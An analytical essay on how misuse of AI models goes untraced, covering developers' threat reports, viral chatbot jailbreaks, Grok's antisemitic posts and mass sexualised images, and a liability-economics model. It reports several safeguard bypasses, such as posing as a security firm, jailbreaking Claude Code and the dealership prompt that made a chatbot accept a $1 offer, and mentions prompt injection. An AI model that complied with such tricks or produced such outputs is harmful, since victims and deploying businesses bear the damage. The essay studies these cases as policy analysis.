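"Threat" covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. "Vulnerability" covers the model's ability to help with the requested harm and how the user reached the model. "Impact" covers actual or potential consequences. Guru and colleagues added the three scores because they wanted to catch cases in which one part was missing or unclear. Security analysts usually multiply such factors, which gives a risk of zero if any factor is zero. With addition, an account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact would score 60, even though no victim was known. A high score therefore indicates a worrying case but does not show that an attack succeeded.

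The share of accounts with medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also found that requests for malware development and other preparation fell by 12%, while requests connected with listing the user accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and those for automated removal of data by 6.2%. An attacker normally needs the last two only after getting into a network, so better detection probably doesn't explain the whole rise. How much of it is real remains unclear, because the risk scores draw partly on Anthropic's own detection systems.

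The study's most relevant finding for the attribution gap is that the highest-risk users "are not always the loudest or the most prolific". The group behind the November 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16 per account. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many as the group did, and several low-risk accounts used more. Across the whole sample, the number of techniques correlated with the risk score at only 0.27. The espionage group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another.

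Even with access to all of Anthropic's logs, an alarm that counted suspicious techniques would have ranked the company's most dangerous known user among many less dangerous ones. This finding concerns how suspicious an account looks to Anthropic, not to the public, but it still supports the argument about hidden misuse. Anthropic says it has changed its detection systems in response.

The study also lacks the evidence the argument needs most, because it cannot include accounts that Anthropic never caught. Its requirement for detail probably means it over-represents people who did a lot of their work in one place, compared with those who spread it across accounts or developers. The researchers also anonymised the data, so the study does little to raise the traced share. A hospital that suffered a break-in can't use it to find out whether one of the 832 accounts that misused Claude was responsible.

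### Attacks that became public because a developer looked

Anthropic's two best-known disclosures concern attacks that the public might otherwise never have linked to Claude. In August 2025 it reported the data-theft campaign in which Claude tailored ransom notes to each victim. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), the attacker targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a filter for similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

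Each of the 17 victims had only a ransom note and evidence of one crime. The logs linked all 17 to one attacker and one model.

That November Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, which the law firm Paul, Weiss summarised for clients. A group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state had tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm that was testing defences, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. The campaign was discovered by a team that Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes as dedicated to investigating real-world misuse. A developer without such a team might have kept the same logs without anyone reading them.

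These cases are also unusual as crimes. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the espionage campaign as an exception and considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies more representative. In that breach, one capable operator directed every stage and used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work faster. Claude Code at first refused to scout the targets, but 40 minutes later the operator had jailbroken it and was running the attack. An attack directed this closely by a person may look much like ordinary hacking. CSIS adds that AI-written code and text can remove the habits and language errors that analysts use to recognise attackers, so the attacker may become as hard to identify as the model.

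Google publishes similar reports about its own model, Gemini, and sometimes connects a user's requests to a later attack. Its Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who used Gemini to look for sensitive account credentials and email addresses. Soon afterwards, Google saw them send deceptive messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Few organisations could have made that connection, because it required both the model's logs and the ability to observe attacks in progress.

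The same researchers found that Xanthorox, a criminal AI service that its sellers advertise as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models. An investigator who believed the advertising would have left the developers of those models out of the report.

### The incentive to look

A developer that investigates misuse and publishes the results becomes publicly linked to attacks that nobody else would have traced to it. For example, two companies' models might each help with 100 serious crimes in a year, and outsiders might trace four crimes to each company. If one company found and published another 30 from its own logs while its competitor didn't look, the public record would show 34 crimes for the first company and four for the competitor. Anyone who used that record to compare their safeguards would wrongly conclude that the first company's were much worse, although the companies'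 models did equal harm.

Incident databases reproduce this bias. *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, relies on press coverage of Anthropic's own announcement. The AI Incident Database even has an entry for campaigns in which Chinese AI companies used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, where Anthropic was the injured party. One disclosure can lead to dozens of news stories and entries in several databases, which then look like separate pieces of evidence.

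Companies that publish misuse reports also tend not to name their competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes a platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude and sent the prompts Claude refused to an unnamed competitor's model. Anthropic says it told the other companies privately, which may well be the quickest way to stop the misuse. But the public then learns that Claude refused the prompts without learning which model received them next.

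Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor private use, but others can still expose it. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* includes a Chinese tool for monitoring critical posts on Western social media, apparently built on Meta's open-weight model Llama. OpenAI discovered it because one of the tool's developers had used an OpenAI model to debug the code. If that person had used Llama instead, neither company would have seen anything.

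Developers can't see all use of their hosted models either. The platform for life scientists accessed Claude through a service that kept no record of what users typed. Some customers need such services to protect medical or commercial secrets, but a developer that offers them gives up part of its ability to trace misuse.

A developer has its own reasons to look for misuse, whether or not it publishes what it finds. One is to stop competitors from copying its models. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic says that between May and July, people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to train Alibaba's models. The systems that catch such accounts also catch some criminals, because copiers and criminals often buy access from the same resellers. These systems are less likely to catch a determined attacker who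 pays for one ordinary account and uses it sparingly.

When an AI developer doesn't publish how many misuse cases it has found, most customers can't tell whether it found hundreds, found none, or never searched. Economists have a standard argument that companies should reveal bad news voluntarily, but it depends on customers knowing that the company has counted. If they know this and the company refuses to release the number, they will assume that the number is high. Every company with a better number than customers assume then gains by releasing it, until only the worst stay silent.

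A developer that stays silent about misuse risks having outsiders discover it. CrowdStrike found versions of Claude and models from DeepSeek on four groups' open servers without either developer's help. Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, reports that the security company NorForge found more than 20 exposed control panels for an AI hacking program, which let the company watch attackers choose targets and direct their agents. A developer whose model turns up in such a discovery may have to explain why it hadn't noticed the misuse, but no developer could predict how often that would happen.

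### Whether publishing hurts the publisher

Threat reports may, however, earn customers' trust. A bank choosing between AI suppliers may prefer one that catches criminals and admits it, especially if the bank assumes that every supplier has criminals among its users. Anthropic encouraged that assumption in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the full version of its August findings, by suggesting that the cases probably reflected behaviour across all leading models.

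Some reactions fit this reply. The title of Paul, Weiss's memo credited Anthropic with disrupting the espionage campaign, although the text explained that the attackers had got round Claude's safety features. The headlines collected by the OECD included "China Can't Even Hack America Without Importing American Technology First", from The Daily Caller, a conservative American news site. That headline ridiculed the hackers and almost made Claude sound like a desirable export.

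Other coverage was less favourable to the product. The Japan Times (2025) began its story on the August extortion case by saying that a hacker had used Anthropic's technology in a vast cybercrime scheme. It called the case an attack that weaponised a commercial AI tool, but did not say that Anthropic's safeguards were worse than other developers'.

Several commentators treated the August report as bad news about AI in general. *Threat report*, from the German technology site heise, expressed surprise at how bluntly AI companies describe the effects of their own products, and expected the findings to damage AI's reputation as a major advance. *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, from Forrester, a firm that advises corporate technology buyers, warned that AI was spreading cybercrime faster than defenders could respond. If readers generally react this way, a developer that publishes such findings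 shares the reputational damage with competitors that publish nothing.

Comments from journalists and advisers are weak evidence about sales, however. A customer can admire Anthropic's candour and still buy elsewhere, or be alarmed by the report but renew because switching is expensive. Investors' reactions are also hard to observe, because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in 2025 whose price could move after either disclosure.

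Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. In its September 2026 report, it described seven kinds of misuse and admitted that safeguards had failed in several cases. It would probably have become more guarded if the earlier reports had driven away many customers. This suggests that the commercial damage was tolerable, but not that publishing brought in enough business to offset it. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose misuse, and it also benefits from a reputation for safety and from drawing attention to the companies that copy its models. A developer with a different brand might judge the same commercial damage differently.

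### Beyond cybercrime

In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, 329 of the 426 incidents caused by malicious actors involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents in the tracker but 57% of those from 2025. MIT warns that the sample is bound to be biased because people submit reports voluntarily. A fake video of a celebrity is easy to recognise and report, but someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot without realising it is one doesn't know there is anything to report.

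The September 2026 report describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these invented people exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 users. The studio also used real workers, who could make video calls to reassure suspicious users. Each conversation Claude handled looked like ordinary role-play, and the deception became clear only when Anthropic examined the whole operation. A second AI model suggested replies for the paid workers, and a third produced profile pictures. Anthropic contacted the developers of both models but did not name them.

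Weapons cases are rarer. The same report describes six operations in which people used Claude for work on conventional weapons, or for related intelligence and procurement. A group in northern Yemen used it to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. Anthropic believes the test failed, because within hours the group asked Claude what had gone wrong. Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally uncovered such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. A rocket fragment may show where somebody bought a component, but probably not which model helped write the code. The Yemen group had also built simulation tools that don't need Claude, so some of its later work may not appear in Anthropic's logs.

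There is almost no public record of AI misuse for biological weapons. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no private company had previously published evidence of such potential misuse of its platform. It described five cases, none of which involved a known attack. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on bird flu in mammals, though filters had confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Two others involved toxins that could serve as medicines or incapacitating agents. These are the closest cases in the report to chemical weapons, which have no separate section.

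Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So the biological record mainly concerns research that could be dangerous, whereas the cyber record includes actual victims. No AI-assisted biological attack is known, so the share of such attacks that are traced can't be calculated.

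Investigators might not recognise an attack as deliberate. One of the five cases concerned a grant application for work on changes that could help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system. Mosquitoes already carry the virus, and Anthropic notes that a deliberate release would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. So a developer that expects investigators to trace any biological attack to its model may be wrong about some pathogens.

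## Why casual jailbreaks attract attention

A jailbreak that its author posts for fun becomes public without an investigation. In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville when he noticed that its chat window was "powered by ChatGPT". He asked the chatbot for a Python program, and it wrote one. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White posted screenshots on Mastodon, and within hours somebody had copied them to X, where they went viral. Other people then tested what else the chatbot would do.

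The best-known attempt came on 17 December. VentureBeat reported that an X user, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to end every answer by calling it a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He then offered $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which normally starts at $58,195, and the chatbot accepted. The offer wasn't really binding. Users got similar results at other dealerships with the same chatbot.

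Fullpath, the company that supplied it, found out almost at once. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, got an automatic alert about unusual traffic on one client's website, and moments later an employee shared a tweet about the prank. The company recognised its product and quickly switched it off on that dealer's site. OpenAI, by comparison, took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to discover that its own models had broken in there.

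### What makes a screenshot spread

A screenshot usually names the product, whereas an extortionist's victim gets only the finished ransom note.

The joke about selling a car for a dollar also makes sense to anyone who knows roughly what a new car costs. But most newspaper readers would need a specialist to explain why the comments in the American retailer's scripts pointed to AI.

People who doubted White's screenshots could try the chatbot themselves on the dealer's website, and some of them produced new screenshots. Outsiders can't repeat a private attack without committing a crime, and they seldom know what the attacker typed. A reporter can test a jailbreak in minutes or phone the company, as Business Insider's reporter did, and Fullpath let that reporter read some of the chatbot's logs. But reporters who covered the extortion campaign against 17 organisations had to rely largely on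 Anthropic's account.

White's screenshots earned him thousands of likes and reposts. A determined attacker who showed off a working jailbreak would risk losing the technique and the account, and might draw police attention.

Even so, most casual jailbreaks attract no attention. Horwitz (2023), in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and said that 99% failed. That leaves about 30 successes, and only a handful of posts went viral. Horwitz was defending his product, but Business Insider's reporter confirmed from the logs that the chatbot had often refused. The company couldn't predict which successes would spread, and the public saw them without the refusals.

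### Which company the public blames

A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, was trying to trace a missing parcel using the delivery company DPD's chatbot. When it couldn't help, he asked it to write a poem about how bad DPD was, and then to swear. It did both, and he posted the results on X on 18 January 2024. BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reported that one post was viewed 800,000 times in 24 hours. His post had more than 25,000 likes by the time TechInformed covered the story. DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI part of the chatbot. Beauchamp's prompting and DPD's update may both have contributed, so the case falls between a jailbreak and an ordinary malfunction.

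In both cases, the publicity mainly embarrassed the business using the chatbot, and the developer of the underlying model got much less attention. Fortune (2024) quoted one mocking reply that criticized companies that "implement ChatGPT based technology without a clue". The person who wrote it assumed that DPD's chatbot ran on ChatGPT but blamed DPD.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, also supports this. It examined cases in which a business had deployed a large technology company's language model and something had gone wrong, and found no response from any of the large companies. Premise 4 therefore needs a qualification. A casual jailbreak is linked to a named product, but that embarrasses the model's developer mainly when the developer runs the product itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

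### Failures that needed no jailbreak

Elon Musk's company xAI runs its own chatbot, Grok, which has a public account on X, so its worst answers can spread without anybody taking a screenshot. Maginative dates the start of one scandal to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. Over the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these posts answered users' prompts, but xAI blamed its own mistake. It apologised at the end of that week and said old code in the update had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

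The next scandal, which did far more harm, began on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the chatbot's account with photographs of real women and children. Many simply asked it to remove the clothes, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

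The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated just over three million sexualised images. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and included pictures of men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Even at the lower estimate, Grok was producing that many sexualised images roughly every five hours, although a still image and a video aren't equivalent.

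This failure was serious, and because it was also visible, outsiders could measure it without xAI's help. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, five days after Musk's post, analysed more than 20,000 of the images and 50,000 of the users' requests. Nobody outside Anthropic could have studied the 832 banned accounts in that way.

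Companies did not respond fastest to serious failures. Fullpath and DPD switched off their chatbots promptly, and xAI removed the faulty code after 16 hours. X waited until 8 January to limit image generation to paying users, and until 14 January to stop everyone from asking Grok's public account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. A parcel company loses little by turning off a chatbot that swears, whereas Grok's image editing was attracting many users. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images.

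In both scandals, the company restricted the public account but still let people use Grok privately. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* notes that people could still talk to Grok privately after its X account was frozen. In January, according to Conger and colleagues, the new limits did not apply to Grok's app or website, where users could still generate sexual content.

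A company would do this if it cared mainly about what the public could see. A more charitable explanation is that publishing a degrading picture of someone is a large part of the harm, so the public account was a sensible place to start. But anyone can make such a picture in private and post it elsewhere, and other people may not be able to tell which product made it.

Publicity did not fully solve the problem either. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that had found explicit material still on the platform. Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened its own investigation of X in January. By October it was deciding whether X had broken the law, and it disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites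 a finding, reported by Reuters, that Grok still sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

### How repeated reports make a risk seem larger

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein present a theory of how a few vivid stories can come to dominate public concern about a risk. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein argue that this habit becomes much more powerful when people influence one another, in a process they call an availability cascade. Someone expresses a worry in public, others hear it and repeat it, and the repetition makes the worry easier to recall and therefore more believable.

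Some people join in because they have little information of their own and reasonably assume that everyone else knows something, which produces an informational cascade. Others want approval or fear criticism, so they repeat the popular view or keep quiet about their doubts, which produces a reputational cascade. The two cascades usually reinforce each other. Activists, companies and journalists who understand the process can try to start a cascade, and Kuran and Sunstein call such people availability entrepreneurs.

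Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. A neighbourhood later grew up around it. In 1978 local newspapers ran frightening stories about residents' health, and Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised her neighbours and kept the story in the national news. The campaigners once decided to take a child's coffin to the state capitol. Officials relocated hundreds of families, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to clean up waste sites, for which it had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994. Later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Kuran and Sunstein accept that the government was already drafting such a law before the stories appeared, but they consider the publicity crucial to its passage.

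A similar process could happen on a smaller scale with chatbots. Someone who sees thousands of people laughing at a company's chatbot may conclude that the company is careless, and may share the joke partly because everyone else is. Each new failure reminds journalists of the earlier ones. University of Sydney (2026), an article about a Woolworths chatbot, mentioned DPD more than two years after Beauchamp's complaint. The extortionist who hides her work gives people nothing to remember, so the same habit of mind would lead them to underestimate her.

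The theory has limits here. A cascade can start from a threat report as well as a screenshot, as the coverage of Anthropic's espionage disclosure showed. Kuran and Sunstein also stress that cascades often do good by forcing governments to deal with long-ignored problems. And strong public feeling doesn't always come from misjudging probabilities. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a reply to Sunstein's work, that people's views of risk partly express their cultural values. Much of the anger about Grok's images surely came from the belief that it is wrong to undress someone in a picture without consent, regardless of how many such pictures there are.

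The Chevrolet and DPD stories are well known because they spread, so they can't show how often casual jailbreaks spread. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledged a similar problem with their own opening example, Love Canal, when they admitted in a footnote that they were exploiting their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic.

### What incident databases record

To look beyond famous cases, Richards and colleagues studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors had tagged reports in which a developer or deployer responded to an incident. Only 48 incidents had a tagged report. The researchers read the 163 tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the editors' own definition. Most of those contained reactions from victims or lawmakers, or comments companies made only because a journalist or regulator asked.

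Only five reports were voluntary statements by the company responsible. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and Google's statement about Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Richards and colleagues observe that the companies could hardly deny what had happened. This fits the idea that developers respond to failures everybody can see.

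But identifying the responsible company did not generally make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known made up 9.4% of all incidents, but 29% of those with tagged responses. Most of these unknown cases involved deepfakes. At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, students circulated fake nude images of their classmates. Reports described a police investigation and proposals for new laws, even though investigators had not recovered any of the images. People can therefore be very concerned about an AI harm without knowing which product was involved. In Westfield, they demanded action from the school, the police and legislators, and no AI developer had to answer for the images.

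These percentages come from a small and skewed sample. The database depends on news stories, almost all in English, and journalists prefer events that are surprising or controversial. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the database overrepresents incidents that grab attention or relate to current debates. The number of reports about an incident is also a poor guide to how much attention it received. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing or they ran out of time.

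Hoffmann suspects that the bias favours deliberate misuse of generative AI over less spectacular harms, such as those caused by a system that works as intended but is used in an unsuitable setting. The misuse that reaches the news is probably the conspicuous part, such as faked voices and images, so this bias is compatible with the claim that other misuse goes unseen.

Other records list trivial failures alongside serious ones. OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) classifies the episode as an incident because the chatbot's language harmed DPD's reputation, which means the publicity itself was the harm. The OECD's monitor also has an entry for the espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Counting entries would give an insulting poem the same weight as an attack on government agencies.

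### Whether the attention costs anything

The security researchers at KU Leuven who doubt that companies care about jailbreaking could cite the Chevrolet incident. Horwitz wrote that Fullpath's success with car dealers had not made it famous "until last weekend", and he celebrated the "viral traffic" by offering a free 30-day trial. When asked about the incident, General Motors, which makes Chevrolets, responded with a statement on the "incredible opportunities" of generative AI. As far as Fullpath could tell, the pranksters obtained no confidential data.

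It is also unclear what DPD lost. Shops usually choose the courier, so an annoyed recipient like Beauchamp can't easily switch. X seems to have gained users' attention during the worst days of the Grok scandal, at least in the short run. The regulators' investigations that followed were a burden, but they concerned images of identifiable victims, and no one opened an investigation over a chatbot's swearing.

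Still, Fullpath and DPD did act, which suggests their managers expected doing nothing to hurt the company, if only through more ridicule. Switching off a chatbot takes little money or effort, so they need not have expected much harm. The argument depends on visible failures hurting a company more than hidden ones do, and even slight harm is enough if the hidden failure does the company none. But a small difference can't explain a large shift in spending.

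### When a joke exposes a real weakness

Casual jailbreaks can also be useful to a developer. As Hoffmann notes, people often attack AI systems to misuse them, and an attacker may need the same weakness that a joker has found. The dealership's chatbot obeyed a customer's instructions instead of the dealer's. In 2023 this was funny because the chatbot couldn't sell anything, but an AI agent that had the same weakness and could issue refunds would be open to fraud. Grok's trouble in July 2025 also had a more dangerous counterpart, called prompt injection. If a chatbot takes its tone from whatever posts it reads, an attacker may be able to make it follow instructions planted in a web page or an email.

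Public pranks reveal such weaknesses with little effort from developers. Fullpath got 3,000 test attempts from strangers in a few days, with a log of each one. While it was removing Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI said that the millions of people on X allowed it to identify problems and update the model quickly (Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025)). This claim flattered xAI, but it was probably true. Determined attackers benefit when a weakness stays open, so they do not reveal it to developers.

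How much a fix helps depends on what the developer changes. A filter for the phrase "legally binding offer" would have stopped people from copying Bakke's joke and done almost nothing else. Training the chatbot to put the dealer's instructions ahead of the customer's would also have helped against fraud. Horwitz wrote only that Fullpath had "put in measures to head this stuff off".

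## How untraced harm lowers the return on safeguards

Most safeguards are expensive, and each extra million dollars tends to achieve less than the one before, so a developer has to decide when to stop spending. A simple economic model shows how that decision changes when most of the harm costs the developer nothing. Its dollar figures are invented.

### A model of spending

Suppose that a kind of failure would do H million dollars of harm a year if the developer ignored it, and that the developer spends x million dollars a year on preventing it. The harm that remains is:

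remaining harm = H·e^(−x)

Since e is about 2.718, each million dollars removes about 63% of the remaining harm. If H is 10, the first million cuts the harm from $10 million to $3.7 million, and the second cuts it to $1.4 million.

The developer bears only a fraction q of the remaining harm, through lost customers, court awards and other market feedback. Its total cost is what it spends on safeguards plus its share of the harm:

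developer's cost = x + qH·e^(−x)

Spending more is worthwhile as long as an extra dollar saves the developer more than a dollar. An extra dollar saves it qH·e^(−x) dollars, because that is the rate at which the second term falls as x rises. The developer stops when the saving has shrunk to exactly one dollar:

qH·e^(−x) = 1, so e^x = qH, so x = ln(qH)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of raising e to a power. If qH is less than 1, even the first dollar spent on safeguards saves the developer less than a dollar, so the developer spends nothing.

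Society as a whole bears all the harm, so its cost is x + H·e^(−x), and the same steps give an ideal spending of ln(H). Subtracting one result from the other gives the developer's shortfall:

shortfall = ln(H) − ln(qH) = ln(1/q)

H cancels out, so as long as the developer spends anything on safeguards, its shortfall depends only on the fraction of the harm it bears. If it bears half the harm, it spends $0.7 million too little, and if it bears a hundredth, it spends $4.6 million too little.

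### Visible failures against serious misuse

Suppose that visible failures would do $10 million of harm a year and that the developer bears 90% of it, because screenshots show the product's name. The developer spends ln(9), or about $2.2 million, on safeguards. The ideal is ln(10), or about $2.3 million, so market pressure brings spending close to the ideal in this case.

Serious misuse would do $1,000 million of harm. Investigators trace 4.2% of it, a share calculated from the invented probabilities for the four links, and the developer pays for a tenth of what they trace. The developer would therefore bear 0.042 × 0.1 = 0.0042 of the harm, or $4.2 million. It spends ln(4.2), or $1.4 million, on safeguards, when the ideal is ln(1,000), or $6.9 million.

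So the developer spends less on preventing the kind of failure that could do a hundred times as much harm. Underspending saves it $5.5 million but leaves $238 million of serious harm each year instead of $1 million.

The developer also skews its budget toward visible failures, putting 60% of its $3.6 million into them. If it had to pay for all the harm its model helped cause, it would spend $9.2 million and put 25% into visible failures.

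Spending on safeguards depends on qH, the yearly loss the company would suffer without them, which is $9 million for visible failures and only $4.2 million for serious misuse. A manager who looked at those losses could conclude in good faith that visible failures were the bigger problem. Outside statistics would not easily correct this mistake. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited.

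The table adds two variations, with all amounts in millions of dollars a year.

| Case | Harm without safeguards (H) | Fraction borne (q) | Developer spends | Ideal spending | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Visible failures, with costly embarrassment | 10 | 5 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Serious misuse, a tenth of traced harm paid | 1,000 | 0.0042 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 238 |
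| Serious misuse, traced harm paid in full | 1,000 | 0.042 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 24 |

The last row shows that poor tracing alone does not necessarily lead a developer to spend more on visible failures than on serious misuse. If the developer paid in full for the 4.2% of serious harm that investigators traced, it would spend $3.7 million on serious misuse, which is still far too little but more than the $2.2 million for visible failures. It would spend more on visible failures only if it paid for less than about 21% of the traced harm. The argument therefore holds only if developers escape most of the cost even when somebody has identified their model.

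Embarrassment can also lead a developer to spend more on visible failures than on serious misuse. A swearing chatbot hardly injures anyone, but the publicity might cost the company more than the value of the harm to everyone else, so q can be greater than 1. If embarrassment costs the developer five times the value of the harm, it spends ln(50), or $3.9 million, on visible failures. That is $1.6 million above the ideal, and slightly more than it would spend on serious misuse even if it paid for traced harm in full. It is doubtful that publicity ever costs that much, given that Fullpath treated its viral prank as free advertising.

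Spending on serious misuse rises with the logarithm of the traced share, so each doubling of the share adds only $0.7 million. If developers' own searches raised the share to 9%, as in the earlier example, this spending would reach $2.2 million and match spending on visible failures. When only 15% of victims reported the crime, the traced share fell to 0.9%. At that share qH is 0.9, and the developer spends nothing on serious misuse.

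In the model, looking for misuse and publishing it also costs the developer money. When the developer spends the optimal amount on safeguards, its total cost is ln(qH) + 1. Raising the traced share of harm from 4.2% to 9% would therefore cost it about $0.8 million a year, on top of the investigators' salaries.

### Multiplying the damages

Economists have long had a remedy for harm that often goes unpunished, which is to make the punishment larger when it does come. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this the multiplier principle and finds versions of it in the eighteenth-century reformer Cesare Beccaria and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. The ideal penalty is the harm divided by the probability of punishment:

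damages = harm × (1 / chance of being held liable)

In Craswell's example, a firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. It could change its operations so that a leak would do only $5 million of damage. On average, the change saves society $10,000, or 1% of the $1 million difference. A firm that always had to pay for the damage would make the change if it cost less than $10,000. If the firm has only a 25% chance of being held liable, the change saves it $2,500, so it may not make the change. Multiplying the damages by four brings its saving back to $10,000.

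Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply this reasoning to damages that exceed the victim's loss. They argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award such damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American law at the time emphasised the defendant's wealth and how reprehensible the conduct was. An AI developer with mediocre safeguards might not seem very reprehensible, but on Polinsky and Shavell's view its low chance of being held liable would be reason enough for a large award.

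With a 4.2% chance of tracing each crime, the multiplier is 1/0.042, or about 24. If 1,000 crimes each do $1 million of harm and investigators trace 42 of them, the developer would pay about $24 million for each traced crime, or about $1 billion in total. That equals the harm from all 1,000 crimes, so the developer would spend the ideal $6.9 million on safeguards. This assumes that every traced crime leads to a full award. If the developer still paid only a tenth of each award, the multiplier would have to be about 240.

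Craswell mainly criticises the standard multiplier for assuming that the defendant's behaviour doesn't affect the probability of punishment. He argues that worse offences are usually more likely to be punished, which gives people an extra reason to behave well. A smaller penalty can therefore deter them enough, and in some cases the right penalty is less than the harm.

Better safeguards against AI misuse may make a developer more likely to be punished. Suppose hidden misuse of a developer's AI causes $100 million of harm. The developer starts keeping fuller logs and investigating suspicious accounts, which cuts the harm to $60 million but raises the traced share from 4% to 8%. The traced harm then rises from $4 million to $4.8 million. If courts multiply damages by a fixed 25, the developer pays $120 million instead of $100 million, even though it prevented $40 million of harm. A larger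 fixed multiplier would widen this increase.

In theory, Craswell's solution is to calculate the multiplier case by case. Here it would be 25 before the improvement and 12.5 after it, and the bill would fall from $100 million to $60 million. But a court would need to know each developer's traced share, which depends on how much misuse nobody had found. Craswell notes that real legal systems rarely try anything like this. American competition law, for example, triples the damages for everyone.

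### Firms that cannot pay

A large damages multiplier can also raise a judgment above what a company can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a possible $30,000 judgment, because either would take everything they own. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on running it safely.

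In Shavell's model, a party chooses a level of care that lowers the probability of an accident. In the spending model, x plays the same role if H means the average yearly harm from rare disasters. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for any accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care. Once assets exceed some minimum, care increases with them.

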